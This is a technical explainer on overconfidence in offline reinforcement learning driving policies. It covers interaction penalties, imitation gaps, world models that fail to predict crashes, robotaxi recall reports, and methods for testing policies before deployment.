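Suppose a recorded driver merged behind a car that kept its speed, and the policy proposes merging ahead of it. The ego part is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, which is small because 40 per cent of drivers merged ahead. The interaction part is $\ln(0.90/0.05) \approx 2.89$, because the other car kept its speed in 90 per cent of the merges behind it but only 5 per cent of those ahead. The total is 3.30, so merging ahead of a car that keeps its speed is 27 times rarer than merging behind one. A constraint on the ego path alone would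 include only the 0.41, so it would hardly discourage this merge.

Selim and colleagues add the interaction part to training as a penalty, which measures how rare a combination is rather than how dangerous it is. If the recorded driver merged ahead of a car that slowed, and the policy proposes merging behind it, the interaction part is still 2.25, although merging behind a slowing car is usually safe.

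The penalty also gives the policy no information about whether a particular driver will give way. The policy has to choose before the other car responds, so training averages the penalty over the recorded outcomes. In the invented log, with no tolerance for small shifts, the average is 1.56 for merging ahead and 0.86 for merging behind, so the penalty favours merging behind. If 800 drivers had merged ahead, and the other car had slowed at the same rate as before after each manoeuvre, the averages would be 0.52 for merging ahead and 1.71 for merging behind. The penalty would then favour merging ahead, even though one car in twenty still wouldn't slow. The critics have to account for that risk, but a log of human driving contains few crashes to train them on.

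### Estimating the interaction part with two classifiers

Calculating these probabilities directly would require a model of every possible combination of paths. Selim and colleagues instead train two classifiers to distinguish recorded examples from examples that contain a path proposed by the policy. The joint classifier receives the ego path and the recorded movements of the surrounding traffic, while the ego classifier receives only the ego path. Each outputs a logit, the logarithm of the odds that an example is recorded.

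Suppose the policy proposes merging ahead 70 per cent of the time. For a car that kept its speed, perfect classifiers would give these values:

| Ego vehicle | Joint logit | Ego logit | Joint minus ego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges behind | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Merges ahead | −2.98 | −0.56 | −2.42 |

Both logits for merging ahead are negative, partly because the policy proposes merging ahead more often than recorded drivers did. Subtracting one logit from the other removes this effect and leaves only how well the path fits the traffic. The two rows in the last column differ by $0.47 - (-2.42) = 2.89$, which equals the interaction part calculated from the counts.

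Selim and colleagues prove that this works in general if the classifiers are perfect, both train on the same proposed paths, and the proposed combinations also occur in the data. A real log contains only one outcome for each scene, so the classifiers must generalise from similar scenes. Their estimates are least reliable for combinations that no driver produced.

The method doesn't need a simulator or a prediction of how other drivers would respond, but it does need their recorded movements. These are unknown while the vehicle is driving, so the classifiers can guide training but can't check a manoeuvre on the road.

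### The controlled comparison on nuPlan

Selim and colleagues used the same data and network design to train a cloned policy, their constrained policy, and an offline RL policy without the constraint. The closed-loop scores run from 0 to 100.

| Test set and traffic | Cloning | Plain offline RL | Constrained offline RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, replayed | 78.42 ± 0.69 | 78.75 ± 0.75 | 78.34 ± 1.03 |
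| Hard, reactive | 68.21 ± 0.95 | 70.07 ± 1.08 | 72.87 ± 2.01 |
| Random, replayed | 91.98 ± 0.62 | 90.74 ± 0.70 | 93.33 ± 0.85 |
| Random, reactive | 82.71 ± 0.53 | 83.02 ± 1.08 | 86.34 ± 1.18 |

On the hard set, the three methods score almost the same when the traffic replays its recorded movements. When the traffic reacts, plain offline RL scores about 2 points higher than cloning, and the constraint adds nearly 3 more. This is consistent with the constraint improving how the policy deals with other vehicles. The random set fits that explanation less well, because the constraint adds 2.6 points there even with replayed traffic.

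The ± figures measure only the spread across saved versions of each policy, not how much the scores would change if the researchers repeated the whole training. Selim and colleagues also used scores from these two test sets to choose the strength of the penalties and the number of surrounding vehicles to consider, which may make their method look better than it is.

The paper calls the plain version "unconstrained" but doesn't state whether that version kept the penalty on unusual ego paths. If it didn't, the penalty may account for part of the improvement. The nuPlan score also combines collisions with progress, comfort and other measures, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer dangerous merges.

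Penalising rare combinations could explain why Selim and colleagues' planner fell so far behind Flow Planner in InterPlan's obstacle scenes, since few recorded drivers may have had to steer around an obstacle. Selim and colleagues didn't report results for plain offline RL on these scenes, so it isn't clear whether the penalty was responsible.

The policy also drove a full-sized truck on a snow-covered test track, where it followed other vehicles, dealt with overtaking and went around bends. These qualitative trials show that it can control a real truck, but without counts of attempts and failures, they can't show how often it would misjudge another driver.

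### Copying drivers who could see more

A recorded driver may have acted for a good reason that the policy can't observe. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) studies this *imitation gap*, which arises when the demonstrator and the policy perceive different things. Its example is a car that learns from drives in clear weather and then has to drive in fog. The recorded drivers could go fast because they saw obstacles early. A policy that copies their speed in fog is overconfident, and the log contains no example of the slower driving it needs.

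The first demonstration of the problem uses a small maze. The expert always knows where the goal is and goes straight to it, while the policy can see only nearby squares. A good policy would explore until it found the goal, but cloning can't teach the policy to explore, because the expert never does. When the expert and the policy had the same view, cloning quickly reached the best possible score.

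Grislain and colleagues then looked for the same effect in Waymax, training on about 153,000 recorded scenes and testing on 44,000. They restricted what the policy could see, for example by hiding everything more than 4 metres away. They compared cloning alone with cloning plus online RL in the simulator. The RL penalised the policy for hitting something or leaving the road. The figures are the share of drives with at least one such event.

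| What the policy can see | Collisions, cloning | Collisions, with RL | Off road, cloning | Off road, with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the recording | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| 6 metres in every direction | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| 4 metres in every direction | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| 4 metres, in a 120-degree cone | 25.2% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Each vehicle hidden 70% of the time | 23.0% | 21.7% | 8.0% | 6.9% |

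Limiting how far a cloned policy could see had surprisingly little effect on collisions. A policy that could see only 4 metres crashed in 24.3 per cent of drives, compared with 22.2 per cent for one that could see everything in the recording. Most of the crashes must therefore have some other cause, such as small errors that build up over the drive.

Grislain and colleagues argue that RL improved the policy by finding better driving that cloning had missed because of the imitation gap. But RL reduced collisions by about 1 point with the full view and hardly at all with the 4-metre view, where the gap should matter more. The off-road results fit their argument better, since they improved most with the 4-metre view. In some scenes, the combined policy braked hard when road lines or vehicles came into view, whereas human drivers had slowed smoothly in advance. The maze results show that an imitation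 gap can ruin a policy, but the driving results are weak evidence that it causes many collisions.

Their RL policy could learn how to act with its limited view by driving in the simulator. An offline policy can't do this, and its critic can be wrong for the same reason that cloning is. In the invented log of merges, the other car slowed for 95 per cent of the drivers who merged ahead. Perhaps those drivers merged ahead because the other driver had waved them in, and the sensors didn't record the wave. The critic would then assign merging ahead a 95 per cent success rate, even though that rate depended on the wave.

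A policy that always merged ahead would also meet the drivers who hadn't waved. If merging ahead doesn't make other cars slow down, 56 per cent of them would keep their speed, as 560 of the 1,000 cars in the log did. If some drivers would slow in response, the true figure is between 5 and 56 per cent. More recordings from the same sensors wouldn't determine it. Conservatism wouldn't help much either, because merging ahead is common in the log. The developer would have to record the missing signals or observe what happens when a vehicle merges without them.

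## Evidence from real collisions

Driving logs lack the signals that drivers exchange and contain almost no crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, a November 2026 study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested how the lack of crashes affects world models. Half a second before a real crash, two existing models usually predicted that nothing would happen. Companies that run automated vehicles have also told the US safety regulator about crashes in which their software was wrong about what another road user would do.

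### Why recorded danger usually ends well

Survivorship bias arises when a dataset includes only the cases that survived some danger. Crashes are rare on public roads, and nobody can stage enough of them safely. The drivers and safety operators who record the data also tend to brake or steer away before a conflict becomes a crash. Public datasets such as nuScenes and NAVSIM therefore contain risky moments, but nearly all of those moments end safely.

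Suppose 1,000 drivers approach a slower car, and 980 brake. Of the 20 who keep going, 15 avoid a crash because the car ahead speeds up, and five crash. If the log leaves out the five crashes, the car ahead speeds up in every recorded case where the driver doesn't brake. A model trained on this log learns that keeping going is always safe, when it is actually safe in 75 per cent of cases.

Return conditioning makes a similar selection during training by picking out the drives that ended well. Survivorship bias enters the data before training starts, so neither averaging over all the recorded outcomes nor collecting a larger log in the same way corrects it. A planner that searches a world model for high-scoring plans is also likely to exploit the error.

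### Half a second before impact

The Wisconsin researchers tested two existing world models, Vista and GEM, and one of their own, which they call the neutral world model. Each takes one camera image and a path for the ego vehicle, and generates 25 video frames of what the camera would see along that path.

The test scenes came from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam videos of accidents. The researchers chose 100 accidents that involved the car carrying the camera, and started each model about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before the impact. The models received the path the car had actually taken, but no information about how other road users would move. People then labelled each generated video as a collision or no collision.

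The researchers measured false alarms by running the models on 50 calm clips from MM-AU and 100 clips from nuScenes, none of which contained a crash.

| World model | Collision shown, 0.5 seconds before a real crash | Collision shown, calm MM-AU clips |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% |
| Neutral world model | 86% | 8% |

On nuScenes, no model showed a collision in more than 1 per cent of clips.

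The 95 per cent intervals for the accident scenes are 5 to 16 per cent for Vista, 7 to 20 for GEM and 78 to 91 for the neutral model, so 100 scenes are enough to distinguish the neutral model from the others. Uncertainty about the distant future can't explain the low figures for Vista and GEM either, because a car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, travels only 1 metre less in half a second than it would at constant speed.

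Manual labelling involves some judgement, since a generated video may be blurred at the moment that matters. The labellers saw the videos in random order and didn't know which model had produced each one, so they are unlikely to have favoured a model. The paper doesn't report how often the labellers agreed. Disagreements could shift a result by a few points, but they are very unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 points.

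Each model generated only one video per scene, although these models can produce a different video each time. Vista's 9 per cent could therefore mean that it almost always predicts a crash in nine of the scenes and never in the rest, or that it has a 9 per cent chance of predicting a crash in every scene. If the chance is the same in every scene, a planner that generated 20 videos would see at least one crash 85 per cent of the time, so it would usually be warned if it prepared for the worst case. Generating more videos wouldn't help in scenes where the model never predicts a crash.

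### How the crashes disappeared

The researchers sorted the collision-free videos from the half-second test by what prevented the crash. For both Vista and GEM, the most common reason was that the ego vehicle left the path it was supposed to follow, for example by slowing down or stopping. The second most common was that the gap stopped closing, either because the other vehicle moved in step with the ego vehicle or because the picture froze or fell apart. These two groups made up nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes. In most of the others, the other road user changed speed or direction, or faded out of view.

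In one recorded accident, a van crosses in front of the car and the two collide. In Vista's video the van vanishes, and in GEM's the car stops. In another accident, the car runs into the back of the vehicle ahead. Vista's video shows that vehicle keeping its distance, and GEM's shows it accelerating away.

These errors all make a dangerous plan look safe, but only some of them come from predicting that other road users will cooperate. When the ego vehicle stops against instructions, the model has failed to follow the plan, and a planner would give "keep going" the score that belongs to "brake". A frozen picture may just be a bad video. The other road user swerved, changed speed or vanished in roughly a quarter of the scenes, and some of the videos in which the gap stopped closing also belong in this group. The figures of 9 and 12 per cent therefore reflect poor control and poor video as well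 as optimistic predictions about other drivers.

### Training on accident videos

The neutral world model starts from Stable Video Diffusion, a general-purpose video generator. Its training set combines 7,700 clips of routine driving from nuScenes with 7,939 clips from MM-AU, of which 6,194 show a crash. The researchers repeated every clip of a turn five times, because most recorded driving is straight. With these repeats included, crashes made up 41 per cent of the training examples.

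They also changed what the training rewards. A video model learns by reconstructing recorded video from a noisy version, and the usual measure of error counts every part of the picture equally. Road, sky and buildings then dominate, while a pedestrian who occupies a small patch hardly matters. The new measure adds weight where other road users are. Apart from a factor that depends on the amount of noise, it is

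$$\sum_i (1+\bar A_i)\,(\hat z_i - z_i)^2,$$

where $z_i$ is one element of the compressed video, $\hat z_i$ is the model's reconstruction of it, and $\bar A_i$ is large where another road user appears and close to zero elsewhere.

During this stage the model also receives boxes that mark the other road users in each frame. Training often hides the boxes from a random moment onwards, so the model has to learn to predict the movements itself. In the accident test it received no future boxes.

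A developer can also draw its own boxes to make the model show another car swerving into the ego vehicle's lane. In a test on 158 nuScenes scenes with invented dangerous movements, the generated vehicles moved sideways about 96 per cent as far as instructed, and pedestrians about 84 per cent. The extra weight on road users made the generated ones follow their boxes more closely, particularly pedestrians.

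The accident videos plausibly taught the model to predict crashes, but the study doesn't isolate their effect, because the researchers didn't retrain the same model without them. The neutral model also differs from Vista and GEM in its training measure and its balance of turns, and it had already trained on similar dashcam images from other MM-AU footage. Training an otherwise identical model on nuScenes and only the calm MM-AU clips would show how much the crashes contribute.

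The path supplied to the models may also have helped the neutral model predict collisions. The half-second clips continue well past the impact, so the recorded path includes how the car moved after it was hit. A model trained on thousands of crashes could learn that a sudden stop or jolt in the path usually means a collision. Vista and GEM received the same paths but had little chance to learn this. A planner would not have this information, because it has to judge a path before any collision happens.

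### Crashes compared with calm driving

The calm MM-AU clips help check whether a model has merely learned to associate dashcam footage with accidents, since such a model would show crashes there too. The neutral model showed crashes in four of the 50 clips, while Vista and GEM each did in one. With so few clips, the neutral model's true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 3 to 19 per cent.

But these clips come from the earliest part of each accident video, before anything unusual happens. The study therefore compares crashes with calm driving, not with near misses, which are harder to distinguish from crashes. A model that showed a crash whenever another vehicle was close and getting closer would do well on both sets. On the road, it would also react to every driver who brakes late at a junction but still stops.

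Testing only scenes that end in a crash also does not show how often a warning would be right in ordinary traffic. Suppose one clip in 10,000 leads to a crash, and the model detects 86 per cent of crashes with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It would raise about 116 false alarms for each crash it detected. A vehicle that braked hard at every warning would endanger the traffic behind it. The problem is smaller if the planner uses the videos to compare plans, since a false alarm then matters only when it makes a worse plan look better.

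### Choosing between two plans

The researchers next used Vista and the neutral model to choose between plans. For each plan, the world model generates four seconds of video, and an object detector finds the road users in it and estimates how close they come. The score has the same form and weights as NAVSIM's, except that a single safety factor, $S$, multiplies the weighted average.

$S$ is 1 if no road user comes within half a metre of the ego vehicle. Otherwise it is $0.5\,t/4$, where $t$ is the time in seconds until one does, so a predicted collision after two seconds cuts the score to a quarter. The near-miss term falls if another road user comes within a metre, and falls further the sooner this happens. The progress term normally rewards distance covered, but it favours slower driving if the video the model generates of the car carrying on shows danger.

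A world model that misses a collision therefore distorts the score twice, because it leaves $S$ at 1 and adds credit for driving on. In one scene with a pedestrian crossing, driving on scored 0.06 and braking scored 0.98 when the neutral model generated the videos. With Vista's videos, driving on scored 0.75 and braking 0.59, so the planner would have driven on.

A larger test used plans from two existing driving policies, ExploreVLA and AutoVLA, in 200 NAVSIM scenes. The scenes were selected so that one policy's plan scored above 0.9 and the other's below 0.2, with each policy providing the better plan in half of them. Choosing between the two plans with Vista gave an average NAVSIM score of 0.637, and choosing with the neutral model gave 0.783. Always picking the better plan would have given 0.959.

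Choosing at random would score between 0.48 and 0.58 on these scenes, depending on how bad the worse plans were. If the chosen plans were typical of the good and bad ones, Vista picked the better plan about 58 to 66 per cent of the time and the neutral model about 77 to 82 per cent. So Vista was not much better than chance, and the neutral model still chose a failing plan in about one scene in five.

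The choice between the two policies' plans matters more in the selected scenes than it would in ordinary driving. A better world model adds little when both plans are good and can't help when both fail. The scores also don't establish that the neutral model gained its lead by predicting collisions, because NAVSIM also gives zero to a plan that leaves the road, which the researchers' own score doesn't check. The study doesn't separate scenes in which the worse plan hit someone from those in which it failed for another reason.

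Still, no crash had shaped the paths in this test, so any clue in the accident paths can't explain the neutral model's advantage here.

### Six crossings with a dummy

The final experiment used a Ford E-Transit van on a controlled route in Fitchburg, Wisconsin. A person drove the van slowly while someone else pulled a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart across its path. In three of the six trials, the dummy emerged from behind a parked vehicle. Two trials had snow on the ground, and the dummy wore black or purple clothing.

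From each trial the researchers took five images recorded before the dummy started to cross and five from while the driver was responding to it. For each image, the world models chose between continuing and braking, and the driver's action counted as correct. Before the crossing, Vista chose correctly every time and the neutral model 90 per cent of the time. During the crossing, the neutral model chose to brake every time, but Vista did so only 30 per cent of the time. In one example, Vista's video kept the dummy at a constant distance although the van was supposed to be driving towards it.

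The neutral model made three mistakes, all on the last image before the dummy moved. Each time it braked too early, which is safer than braking too late. Neither model had trained on footage from the van.

The 60 images come from six short drives, and images from the same drive resemble each other, so the percentages are less certain than they would be from 60 separate tests. The task was also fairly easy, since the dummy was already crossing when braking became the correct action. An ordinary pedestrian detector with a rule to brake for anyone in the road might have done as well, but the study didn't include one.

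Neither model controlled the van. The neutral model needs about 23 seconds to generate one clip, far too long for a vehicle that has to react in less than a second. Its view is also limited to one forward-facing camera, so it can't predict a conflict with a car approaching from the side until that car enters the frame.

### Recalls after a wrong prediction

Companies in the United States report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For a robotaxi company, which owns its whole fleet, a recall usually means a software update. The company writes its own description of the defect, and several reports describe software that wrongly predicted another road user's movement.

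The crash most like the braking-car experiment happened in San Francisco on March 23, 2023. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes a driverless car behind an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a hinge. As the bus pulled out from a stop, its rear section hid its front section from the car's sensors, and then the bus slowed down. The software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and the rear would follow, so the car braked too late and hit the back of the bus.

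Cruise updated its vehicles two days later, and the recall covered 300 of them. The company traced the fault to a software release from January of that year. The vehicle could still detect the rear section of the bus, but its software relied on an assumption about the part that was out of view.

A lack of familiar examples more likely explains the crashes in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). In Phoenix in December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo vehicle wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was injured. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between December 20 and January 12.

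The second collision shows a risk specific to automated fleets. Vehicles running the same software are likely to make the same error in the same situation, whereas two human drivers might have interpreted the strange arrangement differently.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) concerns cars that creep out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stop. Zoox wrote that at speeds above 40 miles per hour, its vehicle could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would continue into the lane. The robotaxi could then plan its path around that predicted movement and be unable to react in time when the car stopped instead. An empty Zoox vehicle collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025, without injuring anyone.

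Zoox stopped all its driverless vehicles, and two days later allowed them back in areas where they would stay below 40 miles per hour. By April 17 it had updated the software in a recall that covered 270 vehicles. The speed limit makes sense even if the predictions are no better at low speed, because a slower vehicle has more chance to correct a wrong prediction before a collision. With braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 20 metres to stop from 40 miles per hour but only about 8 metres from 25.

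### When the wrong prediction is a dangerous one

The Zoox vehicle's software predicted that the other car would get in its way, so its prediction was not optimistic. Nor was the prediction in the crash described in Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022). In June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic. An approaching car was travelling at about 40 miles per hour in a 25-mile-per-hour lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard to avoid a frontal collision. The other car went straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

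According to the police report, the other driver was most at fault, but a driving policy has to handle people who break the rules. Cruise suspended this kind of turn and reduced the area in which its cars drove. It gradually resumed the turns after a July software update that Cruise had determined would have prevented the crash. The recall covered 80 vehicles.

In both crashes, the software planned for one outcome and another occurred. Each vehicle acted as though its response would be safe, so both crashes fit a broad definition of overconfidence. But neither shows that the software predicted another driver would make room. A planner that accounted for both possible movements of the oncoming car might have cleared the junction instead of stopping in it, or waited before turning.

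Cruise reported that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this type. With only one crash, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 4.9 million. Most of those turns probably involved no speeding car in a right-turn lane, so the figure also gives little idea of how often the software would fail in that situation.

### Lane changes without yielding

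An August 2026 recall of 223 vehicles involved behaviour that looks more like expecting others to make room. Avride reports in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that its software could steer a vehicle into the next lane without yielding to a car already there or keeping a safe distance from it. The company attributes this to conditions in which the system could perform "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence".

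NHTSA had opened an investigation in May. In *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), the agency counted 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, with one alleged minor injury. Avride's later report refers to 21 incidents. A human operator sat behind the wheel in every crash NHTSA reviewed, but Avride acknowledges that the sideways movements could leave the operator too little time to take over. The agency wrote that the crashes may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

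Avride updated the software several times between January and March 2026 and finished installing the last of these updates in April. The updates restrict sideways movements and block a lane change if the system detects a possible conflict. A further update warns the operator of a possible collision. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), gives August 31 as the date by which all the vehicles would have the new software.

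An overconfident policy would cut in front of a car and rely on its driver to brake. A vehicle that had failed to detect the car could also cut in front of it, and Avride doesn't state that its software mispredicted any road user's behavior. The crashes that NHTSA reviewed also included vehicles striking stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. At least some of the crashes therefore need another explanation, because a policy wouldn't expect a stationary object to yield.

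Other recent recalls fall outside the subject, because a vehicle can pass an extended stop arm or enter a closed lane without being wrong about where another car is going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a vehicle that slowed for a school bus in September 2025 and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) covers two recalls that Waymo announced that November.

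### What the filings leave out

Recall reports have the opposite selection problem from driving logs, which contain the dangerous moments that ended safely. Most of these recalls followed a crash. If a vehicle makes the same wrong prediction a thousand times and other drivers avoid a collision each time, there may be no recall. The reports therefore show that such predictions happen on real roads, but not how common they are or whether one company's vehicles make them more often than another's.

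The companies also write the reports themselves and have a reason to present each fault as rare. Cruise called its left-turn crash "singular" and "exceptional", and Waymo described the chance of meeting a truck towed at that angle as exceptionally low. Each company may be right about its own crash. But there are many kinds of unusual situation, and a vehicle that handles them badly could meet one fairly often.

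Neither the reports on mispredictions nor Avride's report identifies offline reinforcement learning as the cause or explains how the company trained its software. A wrong prediction can come from a network trained to forecast other vehicles' paths, a hand-written rule, or a sensor that missed something. Cruise's fault with articulated buses appeared in one software release and was gone two days after the crash, which suggests a specific flaw in how the software handled those vehicles. To connect any of these crashes to offline RL, an investigator would need the training records and a way to replay the scene with a differently trained policy.

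## Tests that would reveal overconfidence before deployment

A developer can use a simulator to look for wrong predictions before they contribute to a crash, whereas a recall report describes them only afterward. The simulator can return to one moment and play it out in several ways.

### Forked scenarios

A forked scenario restarts a drive from the same moment and changes only what another road user does next. The policy receives identical observations in every version until it has to decide, so it can't know which version it is in. The braking-car task, where the car ahead brakes in half the trials, is a fork with two branches. A tester could build one for a junction in five steps:

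1. Save the simulator's full state shortly before the decision, along with any history that the policy remembers.
2. Write several continuations for the oncoming driver and give each a probability.
3. Restart the policy from the saved moment in every continuation, many times if the policy or the traffic involves chance.
4. Record the return, any collision, and whether the vehicle completed its turn.
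5. Change something the policy can see, such as the oncoming car's speed, so that fewer drivers would yield. Then repeat the test.

In the following invented example, a reckless policy turns immediately, a frozen policy never turns, and a balanced policy creeps forward, then turns if the other car slows and otherwise lets it pass. A crash scores −100.

| Policy | Driver yields (90%) | Driver keeps speed (9%) | Driver slows, then speeds up (1%) | Mean | Worst branch | Average of worst 10% |
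|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 100 | −100 | −100 | 80 | −100 | −100 |
| Balanced | 80 | 60 | −100 | 76.4 | −100 | 44 |
| Frozen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each measure ranks a different policy first. The reckless policy has the highest mean, although it crashes in 10 per cent of turns and the balanced policy in 1 per cent. This happens because the crash penalty is too small; with a penalty above 140, the balanced policy would have the higher mean. The policy that never moves has the best score on the worst branch, where the other two tie. The balanced policy has the best tail average (conditional value at risk), and would have it for any tail between about 3 and 82 per cent of outcomes. Choosing a single measure to report largely determines which policy looks best, so testers should also report the collision and completion rates.

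If 90 per cent of drivers yield, turning at once maximises the expected return under this reward, so this fork alone doesn't show that the reckless policy is overconfident. Step 5 supplies the missing evidence. Suppose the oncoming car now approaches faster, only 70 per cent of drivers would yield, and the other two branches keep their 9-to-1 ratio. Turning at once then has an average return of 40, compared with 69 for the balanced approach. A policy that still turns at once is acting as if a favourable outcome were assured.

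Forking a simulation from a saved moment can mislead the tester if the fork comes too late. If the oncoming car has already begun to brake by then, even a reckless policy looks sensible. The versions can also differ in a detail that reveals whether the car will yield, such as a car model that always does. To check for this, the tester can run every version with the same random seed and confirm that the policy's actions match exactly up to the fork.

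The probabilities are harder to estimate. A log records how often drivers yielded to people who chose to turn in front of them, but some of those people had seen a signal that the sensors missed, so the logged rate may be too high for the policy. Reporting results over a range of probabilities is safer. In the example, the reckless policy has the higher mean only if more than 88 per cent of drivers yield. Generating the continuations with a world model adds another risk, because some world models rarely produce collisions, even when they start from the moment just before a real one.

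### Predicted and achieved returns

For a return-conditioned policy, a tester can also sweep the target return from low to high and record what the policy earns at each setting. The earlier invented turn, where going earns 10 or −100 and waiting earns 5 or 10, gives this pattern:

| Target return | Average return achieved | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −1 | 10% |
| 5 | 6 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 8.2% |

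Raising the target return from 5 to 10 lowers the achieved return and brings back the crashes, which together are the sign of optimism bias. If the policy had learned which actions cause good results, its achieved return would rise with the target, then level off at the best it could do.

Paster and colleagues ran such sweeps on their three tasks. In the simplified version of 2048, the ordinary return-conditioned policy won at most about 60 per cent of games, whatever target it received. ESPER's policies could win anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent of games, close to the rate requested. They also plotted the returns in the training data beneath each curve. A failure at a target outside the range of those returns may come from extrapolation instead of luck.

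A flat curve does not rule out overconfidence. The policy may be ignoring its target return, as the Decision Transformer seems to have done in the UNREST study, and may still have copied overconfident driving from the log.

Paster and colleagues' work also suggests a check that needs no simulator. They proved that a target is reliable only if knowing it doesn't help predict what the environment does next. When they trained ESPER with different settings on the gambling task, the versions whose labels made the next state easier to predict performed worse. A developer could therefore train two models to predict the next state from the log, giving only one of them the target return. If the model with the target predicts better on drives held out from training, the target depends partly on luck. A weak model could miss the difference, so finding no improvement is weaker evidence than finding one.

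A tester can check a value-based policy, which has no target to sweep, by grouping its decisions by the critic's predicted return and comparing each group's average prediction with the average return that followed. If the log contained no crashes, the critic would predict a return of 10 for going, but with a 10 per cent crash risk the true average is −1. Single returns have a standard deviation of 33, so the average of 100 drives has a standard error of 3.3, small enough to reveal the gap. If the crash risk were 1 per cent, the gap would shrink to 1.1 points, and the tester would need about 400 drives to make it twice the standard error.

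The test has to compare the critic's predicted returns with the actual returns from drives by the policy being tested. In their work on UNREST, Li and colleagues found that an ensemble predicted returns much more accurately than a single model. But those models learned from drives by CARLA's autopilot, and a policy that merges more aggressively will earn different returns from the same situations. The test also has to compare returns separately for each type of situation, because overestimates at junctions can cancel underestimates on open roads. Conservative Q-learning is designed to lower its estimates, so only overestimates are a warning sign for that method. Even with a well-calibrated critic, the policy may still be overconfident, because it may not use the critic's estimates properly.

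### Settings chosen before the test

A developer who adjusts the target return, risk level or planning horizon until the policy passes a test has used that test as training data, as with the tuned target returns in the braking-car study. Li and colleagues varied UNREST's horizon from 50 to 1,000 steps and its uncertainty threshold from 0.5 to 10, and driving got worse above and below the values they chose. A developer who can't repeat that search on public roads needs to know how the policy drives with settings chosen before the test.

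A developer can test for overconfidence by tuning the policy in one set of towns and traffic, recording every setting, and then running the policy once in towns and traffic that were not used for tuning. This test detects policies that are safe only in the conditions they were tuned for. It also guards against selecting a version that was merely lucky. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a policy, each with a 2 per cent chance of colliding on any drive, and gives each version 100 drives. The chance that at least one version finishes without a collision is 94 per cent. That version would look safe if the developer reported only its results, but another 100 drives in new scenes would probably include a collision.

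Testing on a new type of driver is more informative than testing in a new town whose drivers follow the same rules as those used for tuning. For example, the developer might tune the policy with drivers who brake early for a merging car and test it with drivers who brake late. Each test makes the traffic reserved for testing less useful as an independent check, so a developer who changes a policy after it fails needs new traffic to retest it.

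### The same policy in three kinds of traffic

Running one policy through the same scenes with replayed, reactive and uncooperative traffic shows how much its safety depends on other road users' behavior. The Waymax experiment compared replayed and reactive traffic but did not include uncooperative traffic.

A tester can simulate a fallible driver by adding a reaction delay and a realistic braking limit to the intelligent driver model. Suppose the ego vehicle pulls out at 3 metres per second, 20 metres ahead of a car doing 10, and keeps its speed. If the other driver reacts after 1.5 seconds, 9.5 metres remain, and braking at 2.6 metres per second squared is enough to avoid a collision. If the driver looks at a phone and reacts after 2.5 seconds, only 2.5 metres remain, and avoiding a collision would take 9.8 metres per second squared, more than most cars can manage. The unmodified model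 has no reaction delay, so the same manoeuvre would look safe every time.

Testers should also vary the share of inattentive drivers, for example from none to 5, 20 and 50 per cent. A sound policy that can detect signs of inattention will leave more room as the share rises, and its collisions will increase slowly. An overconfident policy keeps merging into the same gaps, so its collisions rise almost in proportion to the number of inattentive drivers. If nothing visible distinguishes these drivers, even a good policy can't adapt during a single encounter, and the test measures only how much room the policy leaves by default.

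The three results should be read together, because replay adds rear-end collisions that shouldn't count against the policy, and a lower score in reactive traffic may only reflect slower progress. The clearest sign of overconfidence is that the policy causes few collisions among reactive cars but many among slow-reacting ones, at places where it chose to enter the other car's path.

### How many drives are enough

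A clean test record can reassure a developer more than it should. If the true chance of a collision is $p$ and the drives are independent, the chance of seeing no collision in $n$ drives is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper limit on the collision rate,

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| True collision rate | Chance of a clean record in 100 drives | Clean drives needed to rule the rate out |
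|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 2% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

Showing that a policy collides less than once in 1,000 turns takes about 3,000 test drives through the turn without a collision, or roughly 4,750 if one drive ends in a collision. At that limit, a vehicle that makes 20 such turns a day could still collide once every 50 days. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 drives without a collision.

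Comparing policies also takes many drives. A tester needs about 2,300 drives per policy to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a collision rate of 2 per cent from one of 1 per cent. Using the same scenes and random choices for both policies can reduce this number, because differences between scenes then affect both equally.

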